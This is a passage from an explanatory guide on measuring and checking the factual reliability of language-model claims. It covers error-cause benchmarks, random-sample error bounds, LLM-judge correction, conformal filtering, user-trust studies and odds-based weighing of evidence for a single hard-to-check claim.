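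An answer counts as "verified" here if a reliable source reported it, even if it is false. One question asks how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. The accepted answers are 78 and 80, but Pan and colleagues describe the case as a corrected tally, so one of them is presumably wrong. A model that gives only the corrected number gets partial credit, though a historian might prefer its answer. Many of the subjects are also famous, and the best models' low failure rates suggest that these questions are easier than questions about obscure people such as parish clerks.

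### Sorting errors by cause

Knowing why a model fails can help an evaluator decide what to do about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, divided 9,448 questions among four causes of error: the model has learned something wrong or outdated, it lacks the knowledge, it reasons badly, or it ignores instructions. They tested 24 models and reported a hallucination rate for each cause, which is 100 minus the model's score. These three had the lowest or nearly the lowest rates overall:

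| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 6% | 20% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 13% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18% | 6% | 25% | 15% |

Claude and Gemini have almost the same overall average, about 14 percent, but Gemini's rate for missing knowledge is twice Claude's. That rate matters most to someone who plans to ask about obscure facts.

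Separate scores can also show the side effects of training. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on mathematical reasoning, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95 to 89 percent, but its rate for missing knowledge rose from 12 to 30 percent.

The researchers assigned a cause of error to each question before any model had answered it, so the assigned cause may be wrong for a particular model. The questions on missing knowledge include recent news, invented subjects and private information, which most models can't have learned. But they also include 254 from an existing set of science questions, and a model may well have learned those answers and failed for some other reason. To find the cause of a particular model's error, an evaluator would have to test what that model knows, for example by rephrasing the question in several ways. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that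 rare facts may be underrepresented because they relied on authoritative sources.

### What 60 random checks can show

Often the evaluator can't choose the questions, because the claims already exist. Suppose a model has written 10,000 catalogue entries for an archive, each with one claim, and the archive can check only 60. It draws 60 entries at random, investigates each until it can tell whether the claim is correct, and finds that all 60 are.

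If 5 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct entries in a row at random would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely. The archive can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below about 5 percent.

In general, if n random checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

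which is close to 3/n.

| Random checks with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The size of the collection hardly affects the result, so the archive would learn almost as much from 60 checks if it had a million entries. Finding a single error in those 60 checks would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 4.9 to 7.7 percent.

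Some checks on obscure facts will be inconclusive. The cautious choice is to count those claims as errors. If archive records confirmed 50 entries and couldn't settle the other 10, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 27 percent. That is disappointing after so much work, but it reflects what the records can establish.

### Why the sample has to include the hard claims

Claims that are easy to check are also more likely to be right, so evaluators who replace a claim that would need a trip to another city with one that takes five minutes to check will tend to overestimate the model's reliability.

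Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 entries are easy to check and 1 percent of them are wrong, while the other 2,000 are hard to check and 40 percent of them are wrong. The catalogue then has 880 errors, a rate of 8.8 percent. If the archive checks 60 entries and draws only from the easy ones, it has a 55 percent chance of finding no errors. It would then wrongly report an error rate below 5 percent for the whole catalogue. If it draws the 60 from all the entries, that chance is only 0.4 percent.

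Checking easy entries, however many, measures reliability only on easy entries. An archive that mainly cares about the hard entries can draw all 60 from that group, as long as it draws them at random and doesn't replace any.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

Sixty checks can show that errors are rare, but they give only a rough estimate of the error rate when errors are common. A language model can label thousands of claims cheaply, but its labels may be biased. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the choice with 100 human labels, which give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and 5,000 automatic labels, which give a precise estimate that may be biased.

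Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two. The evaluator uses the human labels to measure how far off the automatic ones are, then corrects for it:

estimated error rate = (average automatic label on the unchecked claims) − (average of automatic minus human label on the checked claims)

A label is 1 if the claim is judged false and 0 if it is judged true. Suppose experts check 200 random entries from the catalogue, and a language model acting as judge labels all 10,000:

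| | Experts find it false | Experts find it true |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge labels it false | 24 | 2 |
| Judge labels it true | 16 | 158 |

The judge labels 26 of these 200 entries false (13 percent), but the experts find 40 (20 percent), so the judge's rate is 7 points too low. The judge labels 12 percent of the other 9,800 entries false, and adding 7 points gives a corrected estimate of 19 percent.

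The 95 percent margin of error is about 4.1 points, compared with 5.5 points for the experts' labels alone. Without the judge, the experts would have had to check about 370 entries to be as precise. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has one term that shrinks with the number of automatic labels and another that shrinks only with the number of human labels. In this example, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so more automatic labels would hardly help.

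A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge in the example had labelled 13 percent of entries false at random, the margin would be about 7 points, wider than with no judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies every automatic label by a number, λ. At λ = 1 it is the formula above, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Any value fixed in advance gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the judge is biased. The method in *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically, and its estimates are essentially never worse than those from the human labels alone.

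Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the automatic labels were produced. But the entries the experts check must be a random sample of the same collection, and the experts must be right. The judge also must not have been trained on the labels that the evaluator uses to correct it. If the judge shares many of the first model's errors, the estimate will still be sound, but the judge will save the experts little work.

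### Dropping claims until the rest are reliable enough

An error rate of 19 percent may be too high to publish. Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, removes the least certain claims from each answer until the answers meet a chosen standard. The evaluator picks an acceptable failure rate, α, and follows these steps:

1. Collect n answers of the kind the model will be writing, and split each into single claims.
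2. Give every claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers that agree with it.
3. Have experts check the claims, and write down the highest score of any false claim in each answer (or 0 if there is none).
4. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

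At least 1 − α of new answers will then contain no false claims, on average. This works because a new answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, as long as it comes from the same mix of questions as the checked answers.

Suppose experts check 19 short biographies of botanists and the evaluator chooses an α of 10 percent. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second highest of the 19 numbers. Say that it is 0.8. The model then writes about Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist from Bodø:

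| Claim | Score | Kept | True |
|---|---:|---|---|
| She worked in Bergen | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in Bergen | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| She died in March | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Axel Blytt supervised her | 0.3 | No | No |

The filter removes the invented supervisor and a guess that happened to be true. It keeps the wrong birthplace because the model repeats that error nearly every time. The guarantee still holds, since it allows one biography in ten to contain a false claim.

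The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, but the filter then deletes more claims. If two of the 19 biographies had contained a false claim with a score of 1.0, the threshold would have been 1.0 and the filter would have deleted everything. An empty biography counts as free of errors, so an evaluator should always report both how many answers pass and how many claims remain, which may be few for very obscure subjects.

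### What the guarantees leave out

All three methods give averages, which can mislead about a single claim just as average calibration can. The 19 percent error rate in the catalogue could combine a 5 percent error rate on 7,500 workplaces with a 61 percent error rate on 2,500 file numbers. Likewise, a 90 percent guarantee for biographies doesn't mean that "born in Bergen" has a 90 percent chance of being true.

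The guarantees also cover only the model and the kinds of questions that the evaluators tested. If the archive next asks the model to describe court cases, the results for land sales don't carry over, however many entries the experts checked. The same is true if the developer replaces the model with a new version, or if users start asking about people from an earlier century.

Evaluators can fix this by drawing a separate random sample for each kind of claim that matters. Ten kinds with 60 checks each would take 600 checks, so an archive with a small budget might start with the riskiest details, such as file numbers.

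## How should a person weigh a single claim that is hard to check?

An archivist can learn a lot about 10,000 claims by checking 60 of them at random, but someone with a single claim can't use sampling. Many people judge the claim by how the answer reads, which works only slightly better than guessing.

### What people can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Using only this text, participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were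 right.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which is no real difference.

A friendly tone can mislead people in the same way. In a Penn State study, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

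Contradictions within an answer are a more useful clue. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions with answers from an imaginary chatbot. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures in its explanation gave a share closer to half. People agreed with wrong answers 83 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed 70 percent of the time when it contradicted itself.

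### Whether expressions of doubt help

Chatbots could also warn people when an answer is doubtful. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people. Those who saw the chatbot express doubt relied less on its wrong answers to medical questions and got more questions right, particularly when it used the first person. But *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people in that experiment who had no AI were more accurate still.

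Steyvers and colleagues also looked at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct in those cases, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

More detailed warnings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, and the AI's answer was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw a doubt score for the whole answer, some saw one for each step of the reasoning, and some saw doubtful words shaded red. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. With scores for each step, people opened a link on 32 percent of questions, down from 56 percent, perhaps because the scores themselves felt like a check. None of the displays improved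 accuracy, which was 66 percent without them and 62 to 65 percent with them.

People may also misread what a warning measures. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that shading shows how uncertain the model was about a word, not about the meaning. Eight AI users interviewed by Warren, Eser and colleagues for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or the share that came from its source. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had small effects on how people saw a chatbot, and these disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct.

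### How often people check

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said never, and 14 said always. Most of those who check do so by looking online or reviewing the AI's sources, and few compare several chatbots.

Click records suggest that people seldom open cited sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults. People clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an AI summary. Many searches don't need checking, so this figure doesn't show how often people skipped checks they should have made. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge whether answers were accurate, and the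 click rate was still only about 12 percent at best.

People report more clicking than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9 percent used chatbots for news, so that is roughly four in ten of those users. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

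Opening a source seems to help, but less than one might hope. In the 2025 experiment with the imaginary chatbot, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people gave the right answer 37 percent of the time if they had opened a source and 24 percent if they hadn't. Careful people may be more likely to open one, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, most people who opened one still got the question wrong.

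Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which sites 199 people visited while answering six questions with a chatbot's help. Of these, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether people visited them depended mainly on how much they trusted chatbots in general, and hardly at all on the question.

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but mainly when the first chatbot was right.

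### How to combine the evidence

A person who checks a claim needs a way to combine the results. Suppose a chatbot says that Bergen Museum hired Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist, in 1938. LLaMA-3-8B got 5 percent of its answers about the least viewed people right, so we can start from that base rate for someone so obscure.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 5 percent chance is 0.05/0.95, or odds of about 0.053 (1 to 19). Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

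new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

chance = odds / (1 + odds)

If a test passes 85 percent of true claims and 15 percent of false ones, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or 5.7. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.053 by 5.7 gives odds of 0.30, so the chance that the claim is true rises to 0.30/1.30, or 23 percent. Passing a second, independent test of equal strength raises the odds to 1.7 and the chance to 63 percent. Failing a test has a likelihood ratio of 15/85, or 0.18.

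| Results | Starting from 5% | Starting from 52% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One pass | 23% | 86% |
| Two independent passes | 63% | 97% |
| One failure | 1% | 16% |
| One pass and one failure | 5% | 52% |

The right-hand column starts from LLaMA's base rate for the most viewed people. A claim about one of them that passes once is more likely to be true than a claim about an obscure person that passes twice.

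The second test counts in full only if it separates true claims from false ones just as well among claims that passed the first. Asking the same chatbot the same question the next day mostly repeats the first test. Of the claims that passed before, 98 percent of the true ones might pass again, but so might 95 percent of the false ones. The ratio of those rates would be 1.03, which would raise the chance that the claim is true only from 23.0 to 23.5 percent.

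### Finding better numbers for a current model

LLaMA-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so its base rates don't apply to current chatbots. On the difficult professional questions in AA-Omniscience, for example, 93 percent of Gemini 4 Carbon's full answers were right. The test's rates of 85 and 15 percent are round numbers, slightly worse than the best detection results on LLaMA's unassociated errors but probably better than most people can do by questioning a chatbot.

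A user can get rough replacements by asking the chatbot 30 similar questions with known answers. For Ellingsrud, the questions could ask when museums hired other little-known botanists, with the answers taken from a printed biographical dictionary. The share the chatbot answers correctly gives a base rate, and running the same test on its answers gives the test's pass rates. The base rate will probably be too high for Ellingsrud, because people in a printed dictionary are better documented than she is.

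A user who switches to a better model needs to replace both the base rate and the likelihood ratio, because the better model can be right more often but make errors that are harder to detect. In the earlier example of repeated questions, a consistent answer had a likelihood ratio of 6 for the small model and only 3 for the larger one. Combining the larger model's base rate of 70 percent with the small model's ratio would give a 93 percent probability that a consistent answer is right, instead of the correct 88 percent.

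### Which checks to do first

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, since a bad result may make the others unnecessary. The ratios below are rough judgements rather than measurements, and each assumes the user has done the steps above it.

| Step | Good result | Multiply odds by | Bad result | Multiply odds by |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1. Judge how rare the fact is | Many texts repeat it | Start near 52% | Few texts could contain it | Start near 5% |
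| 2. Ask again in fresh sessions | Ten answers match | 3 | Answers conflict | 0.14 |
| 3. Ask around the claim | Related answers fit | 1.2 | Related answers conflict | 0.4 |
| 4. Ask for a source and open it | It states the claim | 6 | It doesn't state the claim | 0.4 |
| 5. Find an independent record | It states the claim | 90 | A complete record omits it | 0.1 |
| 6. Ask a librarian or specialist | They confirm it from their own knowledge | 8 | They have a specific reason to doubt it | 0.1 |

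The user can judge how rare the fact is by searching for Ellingsrud's name and considering who would have published the year she was hired. If there are only two obituaries and no encyclopedia article, the user should start with low confidence in the chatbot's answer. If the only record is an undigitised register, the user can skip the chatbot and consult the register.

A user can ask the model the same question in ten new conversations. If it answers 1938 every time, the chance that 1938 is correct rises from 5 to 14 percent. If the answers conflict, the chance falls below 1 percent, and the user can stop treating 1938 as a lead.

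The user could also ask about related facts without mentioning 1938, such as what post Ellingsrud first held and who ran the department when she arrived. If the answers fit together, the chance rises only to 16 percent, because this test overlaps with the previous one.

A citation should hardly change the odds that a claim is true until someone has opened the source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no link between how often chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in those summaries lacks support in the cited source.

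If the chatbot cites a page on the museum's website and the page gives 1938, the chance rises to 53 percent. If the page shows only that she worked there, it falls to 7 percent. The user should also use other sources to find out who wrote the page, as professional fact-checkers do.

If an independent record, such as a staff register from 1938, lists her appointment that year, the chance that the claim is true rises from 53 to 99 percent. If the museum's web page took its date from the register, the two count as one source, and the chance is 94 percent. A complete register that doesn't list her would lower the chance from 53 to about 10 percent.

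**Asking a person.** The user should ask a librarian or specialist last because answering takes that person's time, but they may know of records that no catalogue lists. The user should ask "When did Ellingsrud join the museum?" rather than "Did she join in 1938?", and mention that the date came from a chatbot. If the specialist points to a document, the document is the evidence, so the user shouldn't multiply the odds again for the specialist's opinion. If the specialist only says "That sounds about right", the user should multiply the odds by much less than the 8 in the table.

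### When to stop checking

How sure a person needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. It is worth using a claim when

odds that it is true > cost of using it if false / cost of omitting it if true

In a family newsletter, printing a wrong year may be about as bad as leaving out a right one, so the odds that the year is right need to be above 1 to 1, a probability of 50 percent. In a published biography, an error might be nine times as bad as an omission, so the odds need to be above 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If the date could decide who inherits a house, even 99 percent may be too low.

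The biographer can use the same numbers to decide which checks are worth doing. After the first three steps, the odds for Ellingsrud's date are about 0.19. To reach 9, the biographer needs evidence with a ratio of almost 50. The register can provide that, but the museum's web page can't on its own, and more questions to the chatbot certainly can't. If the register is in another city and the year hardly matters to the book, the sensible choice is to leave the year out.

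People don't always match their effort to the stakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 percent said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to check. People in the study by Yazan and colleagues mostly checked everything or nothing. Deciding on the required odds before starting to check makes it harder to stop just because the answer has begun to feel familiar.

### How to report an unverified claim

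Sometimes a claim is worth mentioning even though nobody could confirm it, for example in research notes or a request to an archive. Langlois and Seignobos wanted historians to write "Thucydides states" when a fact rested on him alone, and a chatbot's claim needs at least as clear a label. The writer should name the model and the date, and say what they checked:

> Ellingsrud worked in Bergen for forty years, according to two obituaries. On 2 December 2026, ChatGPT gave 1938 as the year Bergen Museum hired her. The museum's website gives no date, and I have not seen the staff register.

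This keeps the supported fact separate from the unsupported one and shows the next researcher where to look. Writing "Research suggests that the museum hired her in 1938" would hide that a chatbot was the only source.

A description of the checks is more useful to readers than "16 percent likely". That figure depends on several rough ratios, and readers may interpret it differently.

In a finished article, the writer should leave out precise details that nobody has checked, because a precise figure makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what happened when Illingworth asked Claude to summarise his paper about using poetry to discuss environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The study had not looked at memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only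 because he had written the paper.

Making the detail vaguer doesn't solve the problem. If the model invented 1938, "in the late 1930s" is also invented, and harder for a reader to test. The article can say that Ellingsrud worked in Bergen for forty years, which the obituaries support, and give no starting date. If the date appears, its label has to stay with it so nobody copies "1938" as a confirmed fact.
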